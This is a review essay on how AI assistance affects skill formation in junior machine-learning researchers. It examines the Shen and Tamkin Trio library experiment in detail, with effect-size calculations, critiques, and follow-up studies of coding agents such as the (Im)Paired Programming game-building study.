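# Skill formation of junior machine-learning researchers who learn with AI assistance

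## How junior researchers learn machine learning, and which of their tasks AI now does

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their abilities from data instead of from rules written by a person. Research in the field is mostly experimental. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train a model, writes code to try it, runs the code and checks whether the scores improved. People learn to do this on the job. A junior researcher (a doctoral student, research fellow or new research engineer who is still learning to do research under someone more experienced) spends much of the first few years writing code, running experiments and checking results.

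AI systems now do much of that part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the change among the company's own staff. From about 2023 they used chat assistants, which answer questions and suggest code that the user must copy into the work. From 2025 they moved to coding agents, which edit files and run programs themselves while the user instructs and reviews. Skill formation means acquiring an ability that the learner did not have before, and the question here is whether people who learn research this way become able to do it. The answer also matters beyond the learners, because today's juniors are the source of future expert reviewers, who can judge whether research, including research by AI, is sound.

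### The usual tasks and what they should teach

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the result. Six of them stressed that the initial planning is very important, though it takes little time. Engineering and debugging take most of the time, and the senior interviewees did less of both as they moved into management. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, divide the same work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses and interpret surprising results, while research engineers write the experiment code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. Juniors tend to do a lot of the engineering work, whatever their job title.

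Students usually reimplement a paper early on, writing their own code for a published method from its description. The description is nearly always incomplete. It may omit how the authors scaled their inputs, or when they lowered the learning rate (which controls how much the model changes at each training step). The student has to decide how to fill each gap, and learns which decisions matter by getting a few wrong.

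Tuning a baseline teaches junior researchers to be suspicious of reported improvements. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, and tuning it means trying different settings until it does as well as it can. Anyone who has seen a better learning rate alone raise a score by two points will ask of the next paper whether its author tuned the old method as carefully as the new one.

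Debugging a training run is in some ways harder than debugging ordinary software, because a faulty run often finishes without an error message and produces a model that is only a bit worse than it should be. One of Owen's interviewees expected a fairly complex training method to need five rounds of debugging. Debugging is also small-scale practice in research, since the researcher has to guess at a cause, devise a test and read the result. A junior who has fixed a hundred bugs has therefore run at least a hundred small experiments and found out each time whether the guess was right.

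Junior researchers have to read a dataset to clean it. They remove duplicates, correct labels and find test questions that have leaked into the training set, and by the end they have a fair idea of what a score on that data measures. Writing up the results comes last, often as an afterthought, but it makes the writer match each claim to the result that supports it, which tends to reveal missing experiments.

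Most of the evidence that these tasks teach what supervisors hope is testimony. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, write that the profession widely regards its drudgery, such as rebuilding other people's baselines and chasing bugs late at night, as a source of the intuition that creative work needs. They offer no measurements to support this belief. Two of Owen's eight interviewees gave a reason for it, saying that researchers have to know the details of an implementation to make sense of their own results. One of them said that "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" was part of doing anything new.

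If they are right, tacit knowledge is probably why. The term, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, means know-how that people cannot fully put into words and mostly acquire through practice. In a well-known 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins looked at laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Machine learning has similar examples. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of the job coping with faults in large computing clusters, which a typical paper never mentions. Research judgment, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and to tell a sound result from a faulty one, also seems to be tacit, and if it is, a textbook cannot replace practice.

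### How much of this work AI does in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software through which a finished model answers its users.

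These figures are success rates on delegated tasks, not a share of all research. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices of task could explain part of the rise. The median researcher there also used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, which hardly any university group could afford. A doctoral student can use similar models, but far less.

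Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a system receives a paper's code and data and must reproduce the results, models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Rerunning supplied code is easier than rebuilding a method from its description, so the test covers only part of what a student does. On a task similar to tuning, making the code that trains a small model run faster, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. AI also helps with debugging. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer using Claude found the cause and a confirmed fix in about two hours, a job that Anthropic estimated at two to three days of normal work.

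Evidence on the other two tasks, cleaning data and writing up, is thinner. In July 2025 an employee of a leading AI company told the workshop behind the report by Toner and colleagues that internal AI tools were helping him generate about a thousand practice environments for training models, far more than he could have built alone. This example concerns making data rather than cleaning it. For writing up, Feng and Liu describe AI drafting and the human editing, but they do not count how many researchers work that way.

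People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. New staff at Anthropic start with tasks that someone else has specified, later receive a goal and work out the method, and at the most senior levels decide which problems to pursue. Claude is strongest on the specified tasks that juniors start with and weakest at picking goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports a similar pattern. When the company sorted its agents' output by kind of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a plan takes a page and the code for it may take thousands of lines. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had also needed at least one human intervention.

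AI is also getting better at more senior research tasks, such as deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged the results. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that models' judgment is improving along with their other skills, but it doesn't show that they have better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred.

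Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a broader but rough index. It lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. A rating of 4 means that AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Anthropic uses much the same definition. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings. Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation group METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that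 METR had found most informative.

### Getting the work done and learning to do it

A student who uses an agent to produce a working reimplementation of a paper in a morning has performed well, but the code would look the same whether or not the student learned anything. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning, which shows up later and without the help. For AI, the relevant test is unaided performance, meaning what a person can do when AI is not available.

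Even if AI will be available for a student's whole career, the student has a reason to learn to check work without it. A reviewer who cannot find faults without AI has no independent way of noticing the ones the AI missed. There may be no similarly good reason to learn the syntax of a plotting library.

Losing a skill is a different problem from failing to develop one. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. This kind of cognitive offloading, letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself, may weaken the person's skills. But someone who once coded well still knows roughly what a right answer looks like and can probably recover with practice. A junior who has delegated each task to AI since the first week, instead of attempting it, has no earlier skill to recover. Studies of experienced professionals who get worse without their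 tools are therefore only indirect evidence about beginners.

### Why theories of learning disagree about AI help

Several established ideas about learning imply that AI help should harm learning. The most obvious is learning by doing. The economist Kenneth Arrow based a 1962 theory of it on the observation that aircraft factories needed less labour per airframe the more airframes they had already made. On this view, skill is a by-product of doing the work, so juniors gain less of it when an AI agent does the work for them.

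Cognitive apprenticeship, which Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman set out in 1989, applies the methods used to train tailors and carpenters to mental work. An expert does the task while thinking aloud, then coaches the learner through attempts, giving less support as the learner improves. An agent that always finishes the job never reduces its support in this way. It may also reduce the learner's contact with experts. Teams at OpenAI that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. An employee at Anthropic missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with a script, and called each one "a lost bid for human collaboration". Those favours also gave juniors a chance to watch a more skilled colleague work. Still, an AI that coaches learners and then reduces its help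 would be consistent with the theory.

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down during practice but improve what they retain. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage, then either reread it or tried to recall it. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). Anyone who compared the two methods at the end of the session would have chosen the worse one for long-term retention, and a supervisor who judges a junior researcher by this week's output with AI risks making the same mistake.

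Cognitive load theory, by contrast, suggests that searching for a solution can get in the way of learning. John Sweller, who developed the theory in the 1980s, started from the fact that working memory holds only a few items at once. A beginner who is searching for a solution uses most of that memory on the search and has little left for noticing how the problem works. Beginners therefore often learn more from studying a solution than from struggling to find one, which is known as the worked-example effect. In algebra experiments that Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, students who studied worked examples needed less time, and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. By this reasoning, a new student might learn more from a clean training script that an AI wrote and explained than from two days spent fixing mismatched software versions. However, the advantage in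 the experiments held only for problems with the same structure as the examples, and research problems seldom match earlier ones that closely.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described an "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps novices stops helping as they improve and can eventually hinder them. The same AI answer could therefore help a junior researcher in the first month and hinder them in the second year. A worked example also teaches only people who study it, and a researcher can add a coding agent's output to a project without reading it. So the effect of AI on learning depends largely on which effort it removes and whether the learner thinks about its output. In one experiment, programmers who learned a new library with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards than those who learned without it. None of the classic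 studies involved anything like research training, where a skill takes years to learn and nobody knows the right answer in advance, so results from subjects like algebra may not apply to training a model.

### How an experiment can tell

Comparing juniors who use AI heavily with juniors who do not would reveal little about how AI affects their skills, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. A randomized experiment assigns AI access by chance, so the groups differ in talent and motivation only by luck. If their later scores differ by more than luck would likely produce, that is evidence that AI caused the difference.

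To compare gaps across tests with different scales, researchers use an effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The common version is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / s

Here s is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, which measures how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. Suppose ten programmers learn with AI and average 60 points on a quiz, ten learn without it and average 70, and the standard deviation is 20 in each group. Then d = (60 − 70) / 20 = −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the group without AI did better than about 69% of the group with it. Small samples exaggerate d slightly, so Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. With N = 20, the factor is about 0.96 and g is −0.48.

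The effect size d depends on the spread of scores as well as the gap between the groups. If the programmers' scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same ten-point gap would have given a d of −1. With only ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a d of −0.5 runs from roughly −1.4 to 0.4, so a study of that size could not distinguish a large harm from a modest benefit.

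## An experiment on programmers learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning on the job. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

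Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a platform for short online jobs and paid each a flat $150. Everyone had more than a year's experience of Python, used it at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. After a short warm-up exercise without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for the two tasks. Each task came with starter code and a brief explanation of the ideas it needed, and both groups could search the web. The AI group also had GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, in a panel beside their code. The model had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct answer to either task on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could.

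The quiz came straight afterwards and had 14 questions worth 27 points, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because syntax errors, which a web search or an AI query can fix, would have affected the scores. They registered the grading scheme before running the experiment, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

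### What the participants had to learn

The library, Trio, is for programs that do several things at once, such as fetching many web pages in parallel. A program like that spends most of its time waiting, for instance for a server to reply. Trio lets one function pause while it waits so that another can run in the meantime. Programmers call a function that can pause in this way asynchronous, and to run one they normally have to write the word `await` in front of the call. Here is a faulty example:

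```python
async def pause():
    print("Starting")
    trio.sleep(2)          # the word await is missing
    print("Two seconds later")
```

This function should wait two seconds between its messages. Without `await`, Python never runs the sleep. It prints both messages without a pause and carries on, giving only a warning that "coroutine 'sleep' was never awaited". (A coroutine is the object created by calling an asynchronous function, and it does nothing until it is awaited.) Trio's *Tutorial* warns that everyone makes this mistake, and tracking it down was one of the seven topics on the quiz. Bugs in a training run are often just as hard to notice.

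The first task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. In Trio, a programmer starts concurrent functions inside a block called a nursery, which does not end until all of them have finished. To start the function above, a beginner might write `nursery.start_soon(pause())` instead of `nursery.start_soon(pause)`. The extra parentheses call the function immediately, so Trio receives a coroutine instead of a function. A Trio developer mentions this mistake, along with the missing `await`, on the Python bug tracker.

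The second task was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones, which requires knowing where errors go when several functions run concurrently. One quiz question was about what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails and nothing handles the error. In Trio, the error passes up to the parent, whereas many other frameworks discard it.

### Four pilots

Shen and Tamkin needed four pilot studies to arrive at this design. In the first two, people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, with 39 participants, 35% of that group pasted the instructions into an AI system and copied back the results. In the second, with 107 participants, about 25% still used AI after explicit warnings, and participants used it on the quiz as well as the tasks. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed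 that people followed the rules.

Undetected cheating would probably have made the two groups more alike and hidden part of any gap. The episode also suggests that supervisors may need to do more than ask people to practise without AI, although crowd workers on a flat fee have less reason to comply than a doctoral student who wants to learn.

In the third pilot, with 20 people, participants worked out some quiz answers by scrolling to code in other questions, so Shen and Tamkin spread the questions over several pages. They also cut the tasks from five to two. With five, the AI group got through more tasks in the time and so met more of the concepts on the quiz, which would have mixed up AI's effect on speed with its effect on learning.

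In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, the gap in quiz scores was very large (d = 1.7), and so was the gain in speed with AI (d = 1.11). But only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the group with AI, and the recordings showed several people stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. For the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin added hints on that syntax. They also based the number of participants on an effect of 0.85, half the quiz gap in this pilot, because small pilots tend to overestimate effects.

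### Lower scores and no clear gain in speed

In the main experiment, the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI. The effect size was d = 0.738 (p = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such experiments. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the AI group. Adjusting for the time each person took on the warm-up, a rough measure of existing skill, hardly changed the effect (d = 0.725).

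A sample of 52 still leaves the size of the effect uncertain. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of d is approximately

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

With 26 people in each group, the standard error is √(52/676 + 0.545/104) ≈ 0.29. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.2 to 1.3. In quiz points, that is a loss of about 1 to 7 out of 27. The experiment is good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores, but the loss could be slight or very large.

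Shen and Tamkin describe the gap between the groups as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives group averages of 50% and 67%, which match the 17%, but the chart published with it shows the group without AI at about 65%, which fits 15% better. The notes to the paper's second version, posted on February 1, list only a corrected link and fixes to a table of participants' backgrounds, so the discrepancy seems to remain. Both 17% and 15% are differences in percentage points. Relative to the group without AI, the AI group scored about a quarter lower.

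AI did not clearly save time. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). The true saving was probably somewhat larger, because everyone with AI finished, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, which capped their times at 35 minutes.

The gain was small partly because some people spent a long time interacting with the assistant. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and one sent 15. Others had the assistant write code and then retyped it by hand. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, calculates that without the retypers, the AI users were 25% faster. He is probably right that the trial understates how much time AI can save, but excluding people for how they behaved during the experiment undoes the benefit of random assignment,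 because those who remain may have been faster programmers to begin with.

The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading ones. This may be because people with AI had plenty of code to read but less to fix. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and there were few questions of each type, so the result is tentative and needs testing in later studies.

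Participants seem to have been partly aware of the effect on their learning. The AI group rated the tasks as easier and said they had learned less. One wrote that using the assistant had made them "lazy" and that they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. Another wished they had taken the time to understand the assistant's explanations.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

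People in the AI group used the assistant in different ways, which the group averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin went through the screen recordings and noted every question, error and paste. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for at least one explanation and 16 asked for code. Four asked only for code. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

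| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
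| AI delegation | Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Had AI check or fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 participants in the three high-scoring patterns averaged (2 × 86 + 3 × 68 + 7 × 65)/12 ≈ 69%, and the 12 in the three low-scoring patterns averaged about 33%. So half of the AI users did about as well as the people without AI, and the other half scored roughly half as much. The high scorers took about 23 minutes on average, and the low scorers took about 24. Delegating the whole task to the AI was the fastest approach, but it saved only two and a half minutes compared with asking about concepts and writing the code oneself.

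The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, finds the result for progressive reliance the most surprising. The four people in this group began by asking the same sort of questions as the conceptual inquirers, yet scored 30 points lower, as if they had never tried to learn. A simpler explanation may be that they learned normally until they stopped doing the work. Shen and Tamkin report that the group mastered none of the concepts in the second task, which they had left to the AI. If the two tasks counted about equally on the quiz, someone who would otherwise have scored 65% but knew nothing about one task would get about 33%, close to the group's average of 35%.

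Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, but those who had it chose how to use it. Whatever led them to a pattern of use may also have affected their scores. These numbers therefore can't show that a learner who asks the right kind of question can use AI without learning less. Nor can they establish the claim in InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, a trade press report, that how developers interacted with AI "determined outcomes more than whether they used it".

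Prior knowledge could explain both how people used the AI and how they scored on the quiz. Of the 26 people in the AI group, 18 had already used asyncio, Python's standard library for the same kind of program. Someone who knows asyncio well can ask one precise question about how Trio differs, write the code and do well on the quiz, and would probably have done well without AI too. Someone who is lost is more likely to paste one error message after another into the assistant, and their low score might reflect the confusion that sent them to the AI. Motivation could work the same way, because a curious person both asks follow-up questions and remembers the answers.

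Chance also contributes to the contrast between 69% and 33%. The reported effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Dividing 24 such people at random into six groups of four would still put the best three groups about 15 points ahead of the worst three, on average. The actual difference was 36 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But chance could easily explain the ranking within each half, since the 86% at the top of the table, for example, comes from only two people.

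Anthropic states that the analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and learning. Fan (2026) makes the same point about self-selection in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such experiments. The abstract of the experiment's paper is less carefully worded and says that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes". Testing this would require assigning the form of help at random, as some experiments with AI tutors have done.

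### Whether the missing errors explain the loss

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. This explanation applies the idea of desirable difficulties to programming. A person who forgets an `await`, for example, gets a puzzling warning and learns what a coroutine is while looking for the cause, but a person who receives working code from an assistant never sees the warning.

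Several findings fit this account. The median participant without AI ran into three errors over the two tasks, while the median AI user ran into one. Twelve people finished both tasks without an error, and ten of them had AI. The most common errors in both groups were slips such as a mistyped variable name, which teach little about Trio. But the group without AI also made many more errors that come from misunderstanding the library, like the missing `await` and the extra brackets, and the quiz covered the concepts behind them. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, which also fits.

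However, as jenniferplusplus points out, the people in the iterative-debugging pattern spent the longest on the tasks, kept running into errors and got the lowest scores. If running into errors were enough to learn, they should have done well. Shen and Tamkin's account can still hold if people learn by fixing errors themselves, which these four people left to the AI. The conceptual inquirers also ran into many errors, but they fixed them on their own and averaged 65%.

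The two people who had AI write their code and then asked questions about it had the highest scores in the experiment, though they probably met few errors. Two people are too few to prove anything, but learners can also come to understand code by studying it, as in the worked-example effect. Typing the code does not seem to be what helps people learn, since nine AI users who pasted the AI's code and nine who typed it out by hand had similar quiz scores.

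The most likely explanation is that participants learned when they had to think about how Trio works, and that errors were the most common reason they had to. The experiment can't rule out other explanations, because Shen and Tamkin did not control how many errors each participant encountered. A follow-up experiment could test this by giving everyone the same broken program and letting only half of them ask AI for the fix.

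This account, if correct, would matter a great deal for junior researchers. A fault in a training run gives even less warning than a missing `await`, and may take hours to show up. If an agent fixes such faults without telling the researcher, the researcher gets a finished run but no practice in finding them.

### Objections to the experiment

The most common complaint is that the quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it may have measured short-term memory more than learning. Roediger and Karpicke's experiment on rereading gives good reason to take this seriously. In sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, a programmer asks what the scores would have been after a day or a week, and whether quiz answers count as skill at all. Anthropic agrees that the study doesn't show whether an immediate quiz predicts longer-term skill.

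A newer experiment partly answers the question about time. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year computer science students 30 minutes to solve three problems in C. One group had ChatGPT (GPT-4.5) and the other had Google search with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten open questions about the work, and did so again 48 hours later. Markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. Among the 55 students in the analysis, those with ChatGPT wrote better code (89% against 69%) but recalled less, both immediately (41% against 53%, effect size g = 0.71) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%, g = 0.77).

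The first of these is almost the same as the effect in the Trio experiment, and it did not fade over two days. But some of the questions were about details of the code the students had just submitted, and students could forget those details and still be able to program. Answering the questions once may also have helped both groups remember the answers.

At least one delayed test has favored AI. Contractor and Reyes found in a randomized experiment that students who could use AI while studying a topic and writing about it learned more. According to Fan, their unaided test scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. These students spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. That may explain why the result differs from that of the Trio experiment, where programmers were told to finish quickly and so had no reason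 to spend any time they saved on further study.

An hour is also a very short time to form a skill. Someone who adopts Trio at work will use it again the next day, and may then learn what they missed. Goedecke adds that AI users might learn less from each task but complete more tasks, and so learn more overall. If they learned 75% as much per task, they would need to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. The AI group's average score was about 75% of the other group's, but by finishing in 23 minutes instead of 25 they would complete only about 9% more tasks in the same time. Even the four full delegators, at 19.5 minutes, would complete only 28% more, with a far lower score. This calculation is crude, because quiz scores include what people knew beforehand, and lessons from different tasks do not simply add up. Still, the extra speed in this experiment fell far short of making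 up for the lost learning. A tool that made people several times faster might make up for it, provided that they still learned something from each task.

The participants had little reason to learn Trio, since their pay didn't depend on what they learned and few would ever need the library again. One AI user wrote that the time limit had changed how they worked, and that they had wanted to understand Trio much better than they allowed themselves to. This lack of incentive can't by itself explain the gap between the groups, since both had the same pay and instructions. But it may have widened the gap, because only the AI group had an easy way to finish without learning. The result therefore applies best to people who are learning in a hurry, such as a doctoral student facing a conference deadline, and less well to a student who has set aside a month to learn a new framework.

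jenniferplusplus argues that the comparison was unfair from the start. The coding platform apparently lacked the automatic completion that programmers are used to, so the assistant made up for a missing tool that the other group had to do without, under time pressure. She concludes that the experiment compared tools with no tools and can say nothing about learning. This is a good argument against the result on speed, since ordinary tools would probably have made the group without AI faster. It is weaker against the result on learning. Stress and poor tools would be expected to lower that group's quiz scores, and they scored higher. The only way that the harder conditions could have raised their scores is by making them work things out for themselves, which is the effect that Shen and Tamkin propose.

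GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper came out, and Goedecke wonders whether a stronger one would have caused the participants fewer problems. It probably would not have mattered much for these two tasks, because GPT-4o could already solve both. A better model might explain Trio more clearly to those who ask, but it would also leave fewer errors to learn from. Harm has appeared with newer models too. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people could consult GPT-5 while solving 11 fraction problems and 318 could not, and everyone then solved three more without it. Across that paper's experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, Fan reports that people who had been given AI did worse once it was gone, with an effect of about −0.42.

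The larger change since the experiment is the move from chat assistants to coding agents. Anthropic expected agents to affect learning more than the chat assistant did, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) later reported that agents harm understanding.

Shen and Tamkin published their notes on every recording, so other researchers can sort the participants into different patterns. But as sicpers.info complains, the paper includes only sample questions from the quiz and does not name the coding platform or give the AI assistant's instructions. This makes the experiment difficult to repeat exactly. Shen and Tamkin also did not measure how skilled the participants were at using AI, which may have influenced both the pattern they fell into and the time they took.

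### How junior the participants were

According to the paper's table, 29 of the 52 participants had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, so hardly any were beginners. Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior" software engineers, which InfoQ shortened in its opening paragraph to "52 junior engineers". A person with seven years of coding experience can still hold a junior job, since some people start coding at school and others code as a hobby.

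The experiment is still relevant to learning. As Fan puts it, whether someone is still forming a skill depends on the subject as well as the person, and an experienced professional is a learner when facing an unfamiliar library. A junior machine-learning researcher who knows Python and has to learn a new training framework is in much the same position as the participants were, so the result probably applies fairly well there.

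The effect on a first-year student who is learning to program and to train models at the same time is much less certain. People without AI had higher average quiz scores at every level of experience, including the lowest. sicpers.info interprets the same data differently, noting that the least experienced participants finished much faster with AI and did not score significantly lower on the quiz. Each group had only two such participants, so the evidence for either interpretation is weak. Theory doesn't settle the question either. The worked-example effect suggests that beginners might do better with a ready solution, but they are also the least able to judge whether the solution they pasted in is good.

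## Coding agents, longer periods and other kinds of work

The Trio experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants used a chat assistant. A junior researcher in late 2026 is more likely to work with a coding agent, and takes years to learn the job. Newer studies address some of these differences. One tests a coding agent, another pools results from programming courses, and a third uses eight years of programmers' practice records. Other studies looked at consultants, patent lawyers and customer-service staff, and not all of them show a loss of skill.

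### Students who built a game with a coding agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues asked computer science students to build a small web game and then tested how well they understood their own code. They recruited 59 students at two US colleges, 11 of them doctoral students, and dropped five who failed attention checks. The students had coded for 5.4 years on average, and with AI for 16 months. The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. Everyone had up to 50 minutes.

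Half of the remaining 54 students, chosen at random, worked with Aider, an open-source coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It edited the student's files directly and summarised its changes, which the student could accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that ran on the same model but could not see their code. It answered questions about syntax with a few generic lines and refused to write any part of the game.

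No group worked without AI, because Balepur and colleagues wanted to avoid the secret AI use that is common in groups told not to use it and that spoiled two of the Trio pilots. The experiment therefore can't show whether either tool is better or worse for learning than no AI. It compares having an agent write the code with writing it oneself and getting some help on syntax from a chatbot. The chatbot was closer to a search engine than to the assistant in the Trio experiment, which would write a complete solution on request.

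After submitting the game, each student took an unannounced test of 12 multiple-choice questions about their own code. A language model adapted the questions to each student's program, and students could see only the short extracts of code included in the questions. Agent users had met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner, but scored much lower on the test, with an effect size above 0.80 (p < 0.002).

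| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and functions are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Weighting the four types equally gives averages of about 67% and 84%. The widest gap was in recognising their own code, where agent users scored little above the 50% expected from guessing. This mostly reflects memory, since people tend to recognise lines they typed. The gap in explaining what code is for matters more, because a researcher who doesn't know what a function should do can't tell whether it is correct.

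The two groups scored almost the same on the questions about changes to the code. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. Because there were so few students, the true gap could be up to about 17 points in either direction. These questions come closest to debugging, so it is a pity that the evidence on them is so weak.

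The agent also hid differences in skill. Before the task, the students took a short quiz on web programming. Among chatbot users, those with higher scores built better games. Among agent users, nearly everyone's game was good, so quiz scores made no clear difference to game quality, but they still predicted how well students understood the code. A supervisor who looked only at the agent users' games could not have picked out the students who understood their code.

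Of the 27 agent users, 25 pasted in requirements from the task description at some point, and such prompts made up 79% of the total. The nine who at some point wrote more technical prompts, such as ones naming the page element to change, averaged 74% on the questions. Scores also varied with how students reviewed edits. The six who sometimes accepted edits simply by sending the next prompt averaged 62%, while the seven who sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78%.

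Even these more careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that students learn less about code by reviewing an agent's work than by writing the code, at least with a tool like this one. The comparison among reviewers is less informative, because the students chose how to review, and those who went file by file had also done better on the first quiz (71% against 60%).

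Students who used the agent reported a weaker understanding of their code than those who used the chatbot, and across both groups these self-ratings matched the test scores fairly well. They still preferred the agent. One wrote that they "didn't have to think at all".

Professional developers report the same experience. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 of them in Bangladesh, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build an application. The developers' understanding of the result depended less on their seniority than on whether they had written the code themselves or it followed their team's conventions. A research group could probably use shared conventions in the same way, by having its agents write every experiment to the same template.

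### Whether the students could build on their own code

Balepur and colleagues then gave the students 20 minutes to add three features to the game: a new way to win by occupying all four corners, different colours for the two players, and a reset button. Everyone now had the restricted chatbot, so nobody could have an agent write the code. Only 16% of the students said they had expected a task like this.

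If agent users understood their code less well, they should have struggled. Yet the two groups scored about the same, with agent users slightly ahead. Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. Agent users started from a better game, which made it easier to extend. A student whose game had no code for detecting a win, for example, first had to write some before the four-corner rule could work. But agent users also knew less about what they were extending. In a statistical model that separates these effects, using the agent changed the extension score, in percentage points, by

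+17.7 (better starting code) − 20.4 (weaker understanding) + 6.5 (everything else) = +3.8

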